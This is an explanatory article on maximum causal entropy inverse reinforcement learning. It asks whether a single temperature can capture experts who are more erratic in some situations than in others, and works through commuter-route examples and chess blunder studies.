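# State-dependent randomness in expert behaviour and inverse reinforcement learning

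## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about an expert's randomness?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use machine learning to infer a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from a record of what that person did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg into a hole using only camera pixels takes a non-trivial reward function. Demonstrations are easier to get. The largest real-world application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a 360-million-parameter model of Google Maps users' route preferences to 110 million trips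 and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the expert, or demonstrator, is the person being observed, whose choices need not be perfect. An expert will choose differently on different days in what looks like the same situation, and every IRL method must assume some reason for this. The most popular method, maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL, uses one noise setting for all situations, but people seem more erratic in some situations than in others. How much this matters depends on the model's purpose, because a model might reproduce the expert's behaviour without explaining it correctly, and might do either without recovering the right reward.

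### A driver at a junction

In a model of a driver's commute, the *state* s is the situation as the model describes it, such as the junction the driver has reached; a richer model would add the hour and the traffic. The *action* a is the turn the driver takes. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state s′ after a given turn, since a road may lead to an open level crossing on one day and a closed one on the next. The *reward* r(s,a) measures how good it is for the driver to take action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A *policy* π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. States, actions, transitions, reward and discounting make up a Markov decision process, and in IRL the analyst usually knows all of it except the reward.

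A turn can be pleasant in itself and still lead into a jam, so what matters for the choice is its long-run value Q(s,a). For someone who always chooses perfectly,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ],

where E averages over the possible next states. The difference in Q between two turns at the same junction is the *value gap*.

### Why a perfect chooser will not do

A perfect chooser takes the action with the highest Q every time. Barring exact ties, that means one action per state with probability one.

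Suppose the log shows the driver taking the fast road on 95 mornings out of 100 and the slow road on the other five. Under any reward that makes the fast road strictly better, those five mornings have probability zero. The likelihood of the log is the product of the probabilities of all the mornings, so even one slow morning would make it zero. A reward that makes the slow road strictly better also gives the log a likelihood of zero, because the other 95 mornings then have probability zero. The only rewards left are those that make the two roads exactly equal. The simplest of these is a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy".

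Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced MCE in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* and tested it on a simulated helicopter. They generated five training flights of 100 time steps each by sampling noisy actions from an optimal hovering controller, then tried to recover the cost function. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, looks for a cost function under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a margin. It performed poorly because no flight that was optimal under any cost function matched the demonstrated ones. The controller built from the MCE cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better. The test shows that MCE tolerates imperfect demonstrations, but because the experimenters added the noise themselves, it isn't evidence about the kind of imperfection people have.

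### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

MCE starts from *features*, measurable properties φ(s,a) of each step such as minutes saved, tolls paid or hills climbed. The first requirement is that the fitted policy match the expert's average feature totals:

E_π[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ] = E_expert[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ].

Matching totals is useful because, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the expert's totals earns the same true reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

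A small case shows how little this pins down. Let every commute pass two junctions. At the motorway exit the faster turn saves 7.5 minutes, and at a side street it saves one minute. Neither choice affects the other, there is no discounting, and minutes saved is the only feature. The log shows an average saving of 7.74 minutes per trip. A perfect driver would save 8.5, so no optimal policy fits. Plenty of random ones do, including all three of these:

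| Policy | Faster turn at motorway exit | Faster turn at side street | Average saving | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs at the exit | 100% | 24% | 7.74 min | 0.55 |
| Never errs at the side street | 90% | 100% | 7.74 min | 0.33 |
| MCE | 95% | 60% | 7.74 min | 0.86 |

The tie-breaker is in the last column. *Causal entropy* adds up how unpredictable the actions are, given only what the driver knows when choosing:

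H = E_π[ −Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ].

Entropy is zero for a driver who never varies and 0.69 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for one toss of a fair coin. Among the policies that match the totals, MCE selects the one with the highest causal entropy, following the older statistical principle that a probability model should contain no assumptions beyond those the data require.

Maximum causal entropy corrects a flaw in the 2008 method of Ziebart and others, which maximised the entropy of whole journeys. A journey's randomness comes partly from the environment, such as a level crossing, and partly from the driver's choices, so the earlier method credits a policy for both. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that this can favour policies that head for the parts of the world where outcomes are most random. Causal entropy counts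 only the randomness in the choices. The two methods agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier θ to each feature, a price on failing to match its total, and sets the derivative with respect to the policy to zero. The multipliers then turn out to play the part of reward weights, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), and the solution takes this form:

V(s) = η log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/η )

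Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/η ), which is proportional to exp( Q(s,a)/η ).

The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equations*, which replace the maximum in the perfect chooser's equation with a smoothed maximum. The third line is the *softmax* rule. The number η is the *temperature*, and its inverse β = 1/η is often called the rationality coefficient. Ziebart and colleagues set η = 1 throughout. This convention doesn't limit the behaviour the model can describe, because multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. As η shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches that of the perfect chooser, and as η grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice among the available turns.

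With two actions the rule reduces to

probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/η)).

At η = 1, a value gap of 3 gives about 95% correct choices and a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, which are the MCE figures in the table. A single weight of 0.4 per minute produces both gaps, because it makes 7.5 minutes worth 3 units and one minute worth 0.4.

The smoothing also affects planning. At the side street the two options are worth 0.4 and 0, so a perfect chooser would value arriving there at 0.4, but the soft value is 0.91. The extra 0.51 comes from the entropy term, which acts as a bonus for keeping options open and raises the value of every earlier turn that leads to the side street. The temperature therefore affects what the modelled driver aims for as well as how often the driver misses.

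Fitting means finding the weight θ. With a first guess of 0.3 per minute, the softmax driver saves 7.36 minutes on average, compared with 7.74 in the log. The difference, 0.38, is the gradient, so each round of fitting raises θ until the difference vanishes at 0.4. On a real road network, each round needs a backward pass, which computes Q and V from the end of the journey to the start, and a forward pass, which computes how often the current policy visits each junction.

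Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is also maximum likelihood estimation. Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient of the log-probability of the demonstrations under the softmax policy and get the same difference between the expert's feature totals and the model's. When γ is below 1, the method maximises a "discounted likelihood", which raises each action's probability to the power γ^t and no longer sums to one over all journeys. If a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, as in most recent applications, the method still maximises the likelihood, but the maximum-entropy argument for doing so no longer holds. Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

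### What the log-loss guarantee covers

Ziebart and colleagues gave a further reason for choosing the most random policy. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities for each turn and then pays −log of the probability given to the turn the driver takes. This penalty is the *log-loss*: small for a confident forecast that comes true, infinite for an event the forecaster had ruled out. The MCE policy solves

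min over π of max over π̃ of E_π̃[ −Σ log π(a_t|s_t) ],

where π̃ ranges over every policy with the observed feature totals. In words, an adversary who knows the forecast may pick the driver's true behaviour, subject only to the totals in the log, and MCE keeps the worst-case loss as low as possible.

In the commuting case, the loss is 0.86 nats per trip for every driver who saves 7.74 minutes on average, including all three in the table. A forecaster who assumed the driver was the one who never errs at the exit would have a loss of only 0.55 nats per trip if that were right, but an infinite loss at the first missed exit if it were wrong.

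The guarantee is strong for prediction, but it applies to the trip as a whole. Suppose the real driver is the one who never errs at the exit and takes the faster turn at the side street 24% of the time. MCE forecasts 95% at the exit and 60% at the side street. The second forecast is badly off, yet the loss is still exactly what the theorem guaranteed. The theorem does not guarantee that the forecast is right at each junction, or that 0.4 per minute is what time is worth to the driver. It also assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and has chosen features worth matching.

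### Whose randomness is it?

The 60% at the side street can mean two quite different things.

The randomness in the model can describe what the analyst does not know. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) presents the method as matching the measured aspects of the behaviour while otherwise staying as uncertain as possible. The driver might follow a rigid rule, such as taking the side street on Tuesdays, and the forecast would still be sensible for somebody who had seen only the average. *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) takes this ignorance reading to its limit, stating that the learned policy should give every action equal probability in a state missing from the data. That goes too far when features carry over between states, because MCE maximises uncertainty given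 the features, and the features already encode assumptions about which junctions are alike. At a third junction, which the driver has never reached and where one turn saves five minutes, the fitted weight of 0.4 per minute gives a gap of 2 and an 88% forecast for the faster turn.

Alternatively, the 60% describes the driver. Call this the behavioural reading. Gleave and Toyer adopt it when they say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and that this matters because people often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks. Economists arrived at the same formula from another direction, and earlier. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models the driver makes no mistakes. At each junction the driver picks the turn with the highest

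Q(s,a) + ε(a),

where ε(a) is a shock to the worth of that turn which the driver sees and the analyst does not: a traffic report on the radio, or a wish for coffee from the shop on the slow road. If the shocks are independent across turns and occasions, and follow a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel with scale η, then averaging over them gives exactly the softmax rule and exactly the soft Bellman equations. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the entropy version and the shock version side by side and treat them as a single structural model. Even the entropy bonus has a counterpart. Rawat and Rust show that it equals the average value of the shocks to a driver who makes the best of them.

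In the economists' version, a single temperature means that the random shocks have the same spread in every state. A Gumbel shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28η. With η = 1 and a minute of driving worth 0.4, that equals about 3.2 minutes of driving. Under this model, the driver's private reasons for preferring one turn to another vary by about three minutes' worth of driving at the motorway exit, and by the same amount at the side street, in rain, in heavy traffic and on an empty road. This could easily be false of real people. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel distribution and the independence of the shocks restrictive, but justify both assumptions by the computation they save.

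The behavioural reading covers several theories that share a formula. A driver may take the slow road by mistake, or may rightly choose it for the coffee. Taken literally, the entropy bonus describes a driver who likes variety for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should. Bayesian IRL, a closely related method, applies the softmax to the optimal Q-function instead of the soft one, which describes a driver who can err at this junction but plans as if no more errors will follow. These differences matter when someone acts on the inferred reward. A navigation system that always picks the fast road helps a driver who would have taken the slow one by mistake, but makes a driver who wanted the coffee miss it.

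Critics of maximum causal entropy (MCE) often object that people do not choose the way the model describes. The objection is strongest against the behavioural reading, which treats MCE as a theory of how people choose. Someone who holds the ignorance reading, which treats the randomness as the modeller's uncertainty, can answer that the model was never meant to explain how drivers choose, and that if it predicts their use of the side street badly, the solution is to match another feature there.

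That answer is fine for forecasting, but it seems much weaker for IRL proper, where the aim is to learn the reward. Under the ignorance reading, θ is a set of multipliers on matching constraints. Ziebart and colleagues advise treating the utilities in their model as "potentials" for inferring a distribution over decisions. Gleave and Toyer consider the step from multipliers to reward weights only "(somewhat) justified", because the soft Bellman equations resemble the ordinary ones. Saying that a minute is worth 0.4 *to the driver* requires assuming that the driver's choices respond to value in roughly the way the softmax describes. Anyone who uses MCE to learn what people want therefore accepts, even if unintentionally, some version of the behavioural reading, with its single temperature.

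### More random is not the same as noisier

MCE is consistent with people being more predictable at some junctions than at others. The commuter in the table has a policy entropy of 0.19 nats at the motorway exit and 0.67 nats at the side street, even though η = 1 at both, because the stakes differ. Ziebart and colleagues note that the relative sizes of the action values control how random the policy is.

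A single temperature excludes *state-dependent noise*, a different degree of randomness at the same value gap. Suppose the better turn is worth 1 unit more than the alternative at both a quiet crossroads and a busy roundabout. With η = 1, the driver should choose the better turn 73% of the time at each. If the driver does so 73% of the time at the crossroads but 58% at the roundabout, and the value gaps are equal, then fitting the roundabout choices requires a temperature of about 3.

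Different levels of noise can also produce the same behaviour. A gap of 1 at temperature 1 and a gap of 3 at temperature 3 both give 73%, so a driver can look equally random at two junctions despite being three times as noisy at one of them. How often people err in different places is therefore little guide to their noise without knowing how much was at stake in each place, and in IRL the stakes are what the analyst is trying to infer.

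## Can maximum causal entropy represent randomness that differs between states?

A single temperature excludes state-dependent noise, but it does not follow that MCE cannot describe an expert who is steady in some states and erratic in others. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come close to concluding that it cannot. They write that MCE policies seem to have "similar levels of stochasticity across states", whereas they expect real experts to be more random in some states than in others. Their example is a taxi driver looking for customers, who may choose more rationally in some districts than in others, depending on the potential profit or the density of the streets.

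Their reason is that the temperature η is the model's only control over randomness and acts on all states equally. They also restate MCE as a problem without an entropy bonus. The driver maximises reward, subject to a limit on how far the policy as a whole may stray from random action:

maximise E_π[ Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] subject to E_π[ Σ γ^t η KL(s_t) ] ≤ α.

Here KL(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the driver's policy in state s is from a uniformly random choice. With k actions, it equals ln k minus the policy entropy. At a junction with two turns, it ranges from 0 for a driver who takes each turn with equal probability to 0.69 nats for a driver who always takes the same turn.

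The proof that the two problems share a solution is short. Take the policy that MCE selects and set α to that policy's own total divergence. If another policy earned more reward without exceeding α, it would also score higher on reward minus divergence. But MCE already maximises reward minus divergence, so there is no such policy. (The printed proof adds the two terms where it should subtract them, but the argument works once the sign is corrected.)

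Bui and colleagues infer that the divergence term has a "fixed structure" and that the model therefore cannot properly control or learn how random the policy is. They propose giving each state its own entropy weight μ(s).

### One limit on the total

The restatement is correct, but it does not support the criticism. A limit on total divergence does not set the divergence in each state, and the best amounts usually differ between states.

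The commuter example shows this, with 7.5 minutes at stake at the motorway exit and one minute at the side street. The MCE policy takes the faster turn 95% of the time at the exit and 60% at the side street, diverging from random choice by 0.50 and 0.02 nats, or 0.52 in total. Splitting the same 0.52 nats equally would mean taking the faster turn 84% of the time at both junctions, and the driver would save 7.18 minutes a trip instead of 7.74. A driver who maximises reward under the limit is therefore more careful at the junction where more time is at stake.

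With a single temperature, the ratio of added reward to added divergence is the same across states. Raising the share of fast turns by one percentage point adds 0.03 units of reward and 0.03 nats of divergence at the exit, and 0.004 units and 0.004 nats at the side street. The ratio is η = 1 at both junctions. If the ratios differed, the driver could gain reward without increasing total divergence by taking slightly more care at one junction and slightly less at the other.

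Robotics researchers rely on this property. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that trains a robot to succeed at a task while acting as randomly as possible. Setting the temperature by hand for each task was difficult, so the user instead sets a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm finds the temperature, which is the multiplier on that constraint. Haarnoja and colleagues call forcing the entropy to a fixed value "a poor solution", because the robot should explore where the best action is uncertain and act almost deterministically where good and bad actions are clearly distinct. When every state offers the same number of actions, setting a minimum average entropy is equivalent to setting a maximum average divergence from random choice. Bui and colleagues object to this constraint as too rigid, while Haarnoja and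 colleagues chose it because it lets entropy vary between states.

η still affects every state, but it does so by scaling the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two turns' probabilities). If the value gaps stay fixed, doubling η halves the log-odds everywhere. The probability of the commuter's more likely turn then falls from 95% to 82% at the exit and from 60% to 55% at the side street, so the levels of randomness remain very different.

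This also weakens the part of the taxi example about money. A driver who chooses carefully when a lot of money is at stake, and carelessly when little is, behaves as MCE predicts with a single temperature. Street density is a better example of state-dependent randomness, because dense streets could confuse a driver without changing the value of any turn.

### Any pattern fits if the reward is free

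Randomness in an MCE policy depends on the stakes, which the analyst infers from the behaviour, so the patterns MCE can represent depend on how freely the stakes can vary. If the reward can take any value for every state and action, MCE can reproduce any pattern of randomness in which every action has positive probability.

To see why, take logarithms of the softmax rule, which gives η ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives

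r(s,a) = η ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

Every MCE policy satisfies this equation. The useful step is to run it backwards. Choose any policy that gives every action positive probability, choose any function V of the state whatever, and let the equation define a reward. With that reward,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] = η ln π(a|s) + V(s),

and the smoothed maximum over actions is

η ln Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/η ) = V(s) + η ln Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s),

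because the probabilities sum to one. The chosen V therefore solves the soft Bellman equations, and the softmax of Q is the chosen policy.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this result, including the remaining step, that the equations have no other solution. The proof considers the difference between the true soft value and the chosen V in each state. The smallest difference must be at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative when γ is below 1. The largest must be at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The difference is therefore zero in every state.

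The simplest choice is V = 0. The reward for each turn is then η times the log of its probability, and the driver's choices depend only on the present turn. If a driver chooses the better turn 95% of the time at one junction and 60% at another, and η = 1, the rewards are −0.05 and −3.00 at the first junction and −0.51 and −0.92 at the second. These rewards restate the driver's choice probabilities but don't explain them. However, Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator like this one.

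The fit always succeeds because the rewards have more free parameters than the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to choose, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n degrees of freedom correspond to the n arbitrary values V(s).

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly generated problem of 10 states and 5 actions, which has 50 rewards and 40 independent action probabilities. They searched for a reward that would reproduce a known policy, starting from six random initial guesses. The fitted policy matched the known one with errors of the order of 0.0001, but the fitted reward was wrong. They supplied the exact policy and transition probabilities, so sampling error did not cause the mismatch. The good fit is not evidence for MCE as a theory of behaviour, because any other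 policy that gives every action a positive probability would have fitted too.

Feature matching leads to the same result. If the model has one feature for each state and action, equal to 1 when the driver takes that turn at that junction and 0 otherwise, the feature totals are (discounted) counts of how often the driver takes each turn at each junction. Only one policy produces a given set of counts, so maximizing entropy does not affect which policy is chosen. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove more generally that, with no restriction or penalty on the reward, running MCE IRL and then computing the optimal policy returns exactly the expert's counts.

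Recent theory builds on this exact match. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the task as finding a reward whose optimal policy equals the expert's distribution over actions in each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the description of these rewards from finite to continuous problems. Rewards that give the same behaviour still differ only by an arbitrary function of the state, which enters as V does above, and in their values at states and actions that never occur.

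MCE with an unrestricted reward can therefore represent randomness that differs between states, but hardly anyone could use that version. Ho and Ermon call exact matching impractical because a real log is finite, and in a large environment most combinations of state and action never appear in it. A model that matched the log exactly would never take an action that the log happened to lack. Analysts therefore restrict the reward, and each restriction removes some of the freedom that made the exact fit possible.

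### Where the fit fails

**Rewards that depend on the state alone.** Many IRL methods let the reward depend on where the driver is but not on which turn they take. Bui and colleagues include such rewards in their robot experiments because earlier work had found that they carry over better to changed environments. There are only n of these rewards, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, which leaves n − 1 free numbers to fit n(k − 1) probabilities. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, this means fitting 40 probabilities with 9 numbers.

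Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for a fit. There must be a function V such that, for every state s and every pair of actions a and b,

η ln( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ ( E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b] ).

In words, two turns can differ in probability only if they lead to different places. Suppose that at two crossroads, the left turn leads onto the same ring road and the right turn onto the same high street. The right-hand side is then the same at both crossroads, and so are the odds. MCE therefore imposes equal randomness in this case, and no reward of this kind can fit a driver who is 95% consistent at one crossroads and 60% at the other.

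Engineers often model steering and similar tasks with a reward that is quadratic in the state and action, and assume that the next state is a linear function of both plus normally distributed noise. Cao and colleagues solve the one-dimensional version and find that the optimal policy is a normal distribution whose mean shifts in proportion to the state but whose variance is the same in every state.

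In lane keeping, for example, the state is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the action is the driver's steering correction. The model allows larger corrections further from the centre, but their variance must be the same everywhere. This is because the variance of the softmax policy depends on the curvature of Q around the best correction, and a quadratic Q has the same curvature everywhere. Modelling a driver whose steering becomes more variable near the kerb therefore requires a different reward function or a different noise model.

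In tasks of fixed length, the policy may change over time. Cao and colleagues show that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward, provided the reward may also change over time. They point out that if the reward must stay constant over time, there may be no reward that makes the policy optimal.

Tiredness can change how random an expert's choices are. For example, a driver might take the better turn at a junction 95% of the time at the start of a shift and 60% at the end, even though both turns lead to the same road. If the reward is constant, the difference in value between the turns is too, so maximum causal entropy gives the better turn the same probability throughout the shift. The analyst can avoid this by adding the hour to the state, but then needs enough data from each hour.

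**A few shared features.** This is the usual case in work on route choice. The reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s,a) of d features, with the same weights at every junction. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the condition for a match as a set of linear equations, which for one driver are

η ln π(a|s) = w·φ(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] − V(s).

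There are nk equations, but only n values and d weights to satisfy them. The values are needed to make the probabilities in each state sum to one, which leaves d weights to reproduce n(k − 1) probabilities. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, three features would leave 3 weights to reproduce 40 probabilities.

Ho and Ermon warn that methods using such linear classes generally fail to recover the expert's policy without very carefully designed features. Even when they fail, the learned policy need not be equally random in every state. As the commuter's two junctions show, MCE with shared features can represent differences in randomness, but only those that the features produce.

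With a finite reward, maximum causal entropy gives every available action a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. Matching an expert who never takes an available action would require a reward of minus infinity. However, the analyst can make the mismatch as small as they like by increasing the gap in value between the actions. With two actions and η = 1, a gap of 7 produces about one wrong turn in 1,100, and a gap of 14 produces about one in 1.2 million. If the driver never takes a turn because it is illegal, it makes sense to remove that turn from the list of actions at that junction.

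Bui and colleagues count the mismatch with deterministic experts as another reason to make randomness adjustable. Entropy weights do not remove this mismatch, because with any positive μ(s) the policy is still a softmax and gives every action some probability. A small weight in a given state only makes the policy nearly deterministic there, as a large value gap would.

### Two junctions with the same saving

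The shared-feature case deserves a worked example, because it is where the charge has the most practical force. At two junctions, X and Y, the right turn saves one minute. Either way the driver rejoins the same road, so nothing later in the journey depends on the choice. The log contains equally many visits to each junction, and the driver turns right 95% of the time at X and 60% at Y. Three models give the following fits:

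| Model | Value gap at X | Value gap at Y | Noise at X | Noise at Y | Predicted right turns, X | Predicted right turns, Y | Log-loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE, free rewards | 2.94 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.44 |
| MCE, one time coefficient | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1 | 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.53 |
| One time coefficient with entropy weights | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.47 | 95% | 60% | 0.44 |

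With free rewards, each gap is the log-odds of the observed choice: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 at X and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 at Y. These gaps fit exactly, but they imply that the right turn is worth about seven times as much to the driver at X as at Y, although it saves one minute at both.

With one time coefficient, the gap must be the same at both junctions, and so must the predictions. MCE requires only that the model save as many minutes as the driver does. The driver saves 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 minutes over one visit to each junction, so the model must turn right 77.5% of the time at both, which requires a coefficient of ln(0.775/0.225) = 1.24. The model then matches the driver's total time saved, but its predicted probability of turning right is too low at X and too high at Y.

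The model with one coefficient has a log-likelihood about 0.10 nats per decision lower than the model with free rewards. For a log with 100 visits to each junction and exactly these proportions, that makes the data nearly 300 million times less likely under the model with one coefficient. An analyst who compared only the minutes saved would miss the error, but tabulating the choices by junction would reveal it immediately.

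The model in the third row has a single time coefficient, fixed at 1 to set the scale, and lets the noise differ between X and Y. The gap divided by the noise determines each probability. This ratio is 1/0.34, or 2.94, at X and 1/2.47, or 0.41, at Y. These ratios equal the free-reward gaps, so the two models make identical predictions. According to this fit, a minute is worth the same to the driver everywhere, but the driver's choices are about seven times as noisy at Y as at X.

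Both exact fits use two adjustable numbers to match two observed frequencies, while MCE with one time coefficient has only one adjustable number. Its poor forecast comes from combining two assumptions, that a minute is worth the same at both junctions and that noise is the same at both. Dropping either assumption corrects the forecast.

### What remains of the charge

The trade between reward and noise is not special to this example. Take any policy that a model with entropy weights can produce, with its own Q and V. It gives every action positive probability, so ordinary MCE can produce it as well, for instance with the reward

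(η/μ(s)) ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

The formula rescales each action's advantage over the state's soft value by that state's noise weight. Where the weighted model has high noise, MCE produces the same behaviour with small differences in value between actions. Entropy weights therefore don't expand the set of policies that MCE can represent when the reward is unrestricted, though they can expand it greatly when the reward is restricted. Consistent with this, Bui and colleagues tested their model on only one set of human data, taxi routes, and used only linear rewards there.

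A more flexible reward function cannot always replace free rewards. If the analyst's features are identical at junctions X and Y, a neural network that computes the reward from them will give the same gap at both. A network that computes μ(s) from those features will also give the same weight at both, so entropy weights don't help either. Both networks need data that distinguish the two junctions.

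Suppose the junctions differ in their number of lanes, with Y being the wider and more confusing one. In a linear reward, the number of lanes adds the same amount to both turns, so it cancels out of the value gap. To affect the choice, it would have to be multiplied by the minutes saved, and an analyst has to think of including that product. In an entropy weight, the number of lanes changes the randomness directly. This seems to be the best argument for the proposal. If drivers become noisier at wide junctions, a weight on lanes expresses that with one number that also applies to wide junctions the driver has never visited. Free rewards fitted separately to each junction can't be applied to unvisited ones.

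The other part of the charge that holds is about explanation. When the structure of the problem does not produce a difference in randomness, MCE with free rewards can explain it only by a difference in what the driver gains from each action. It fits a confused driver as precisely as an indifferent one, but the fitted rewards imply that both are indifferent. This hardly matters if the only goal is to forecast next week's traffic on the same roads. But Cao and colleagues stress that IRL usually seeks a reward that predicts what people will do when circumstances change, and for that purpose the explanation matters.

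Suppose the city retimes the lights so that the right turn at Y saves three minutes instead of one. Three explanations fit the original log perfectly, but they don't all give the same forecast. If the driver went left 40% of the time because a minute at Y is worth only 0.41, the new gap is 1.22 and right turns rise from 60% to 77%. The forecast is also 77% if a minute is worth 1 and the noise at Y is 2.47. But if a minute is worth 2.94 at Y, as it appears to be at X, and the left turn passes a coffee shop whose appeal, at 2.54, nearly cancelled the value of the minute saved, the new gap is about 6.3 and the driver will turn right 99.8% of the time.

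## How much does the randomness of human experts vary between situations?

In the example of junctions X and Y, we assumed that the right turn saves one minute at both. With real experts, researchers have to measure what each option is worth without using the experts' choices, because stakes inferred from those choices can explain any pattern of randomness.

A researcher who has independent values for the options can compare how often people choose the better one across situations with the same value gap. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the options and rewards fixed, change the time available, the mental load or the complexity of the problem, and see whether choices become more erratic.

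Either comparison should be made one person at a time. Suppose 60 out of 100 commuters always turn right at Y and the other 40 always turn left. The pooled log shows 60% right turns, as it would on average if every driver turned right at random 60% of the time. Repeat visits distinguish the two cases, because two visits by the same driver always agree if drivers have fixed habits but agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if each driver chooses at random. This test requires a log that identifies the drivers.

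Chess comes closest to meeting these conditions, because computers play it far better than people and can evaluate every move without knowing which one the player chose.

### Endgames with known answers

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these, and a *tablebase* lists whether each is won, drawn or lost if both sides play perfectly. A move is a blunder if it worsens that result for the player who makes it. The data contain 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They exclude positions in which no blunder was possible, such as those already lost. The analysis of amateurs concentrates on games in which each side had three minutes for all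 its moves.

The best predictor of error was the share x of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the error rate of somebody who picks a move blindly. Anderson and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the relationship quite well. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular blunder. With n legal moves, of which b are blunders,

error rate = b / ( c(n − b) + b ) = x / ( c − (c − 1)x ).

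The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players, which gives these error rates:

| Share of moves that are blunders | Blind choice | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

This rule is a softmax with a single temperature, for a game in which all good moves are equally good and all blunders are equally bad. Each good move is then c = exp(gap/η) times as likely as each blunder, where gap is the difference in value between them and η is the temperature. The fitted values imply a gap of 2.7 times the temperature for amateurs and 4.6 times for top players. Anderson and colleagues point out that the rule is cruder than the usual economic models of noisy choice, because it treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning it into a loss.

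A constant-noise model can therefore explain large differences in error rate. On the amateur curve, the error rate rises about fiftyfold between x = 10% and x = 90% with no change in temperature, because there are more ways to go wrong.

Danger even outweighs large differences in skill. Chess players are graded by Elo ratings, and most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000. A player rated 400 points above their opponent scores about 0.91 per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Raising x by 0.2 increased errors more than lowering the rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at x = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at x = 0.3. The fitted curves give the same ordering, with blunder rates of 8.3% for the top players and 2.8% for the amateurs, so state-dependent noise isn't needed to explain this result either.

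### Same number of blunders, different error rates

The curve shows averages over a huge number of positions, and positions with the same x could still differ. Anderson and colleagues tested this by training an algorithm to predict blunders.

The first test was to predict which of 600,000 amateur decisions were blunders. Half of them were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using only x, the algorithm was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% using only ratings and 53% using only time left. Using all the information together raised this to 75%, so everything except x seems unimportant.

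The next test held both the number of legal moves and the number of blunders fixed, so x could not help predict errors. The algorithm still reached 70% on average by using the opponent's possible replies, such as how many of them would be blunders. Adding ratings and time left raised this only to 71%. So positions with the same numbers of legal moves and blunders still differ a lot in how often people blunder.

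A rough estimate assumes that the sample is balanced and that the algorithm is equally accurate on blunders and good moves. An accuracy of 70% then means that the odds of a blunder are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the positions the algorithm flags as in the rest. If c is centred on 15, it is about 6 in the flagged positions and 35 in the others. With equal value gaps, the temperature would have to be nearly twice as high in the flagged positions to produce this difference.

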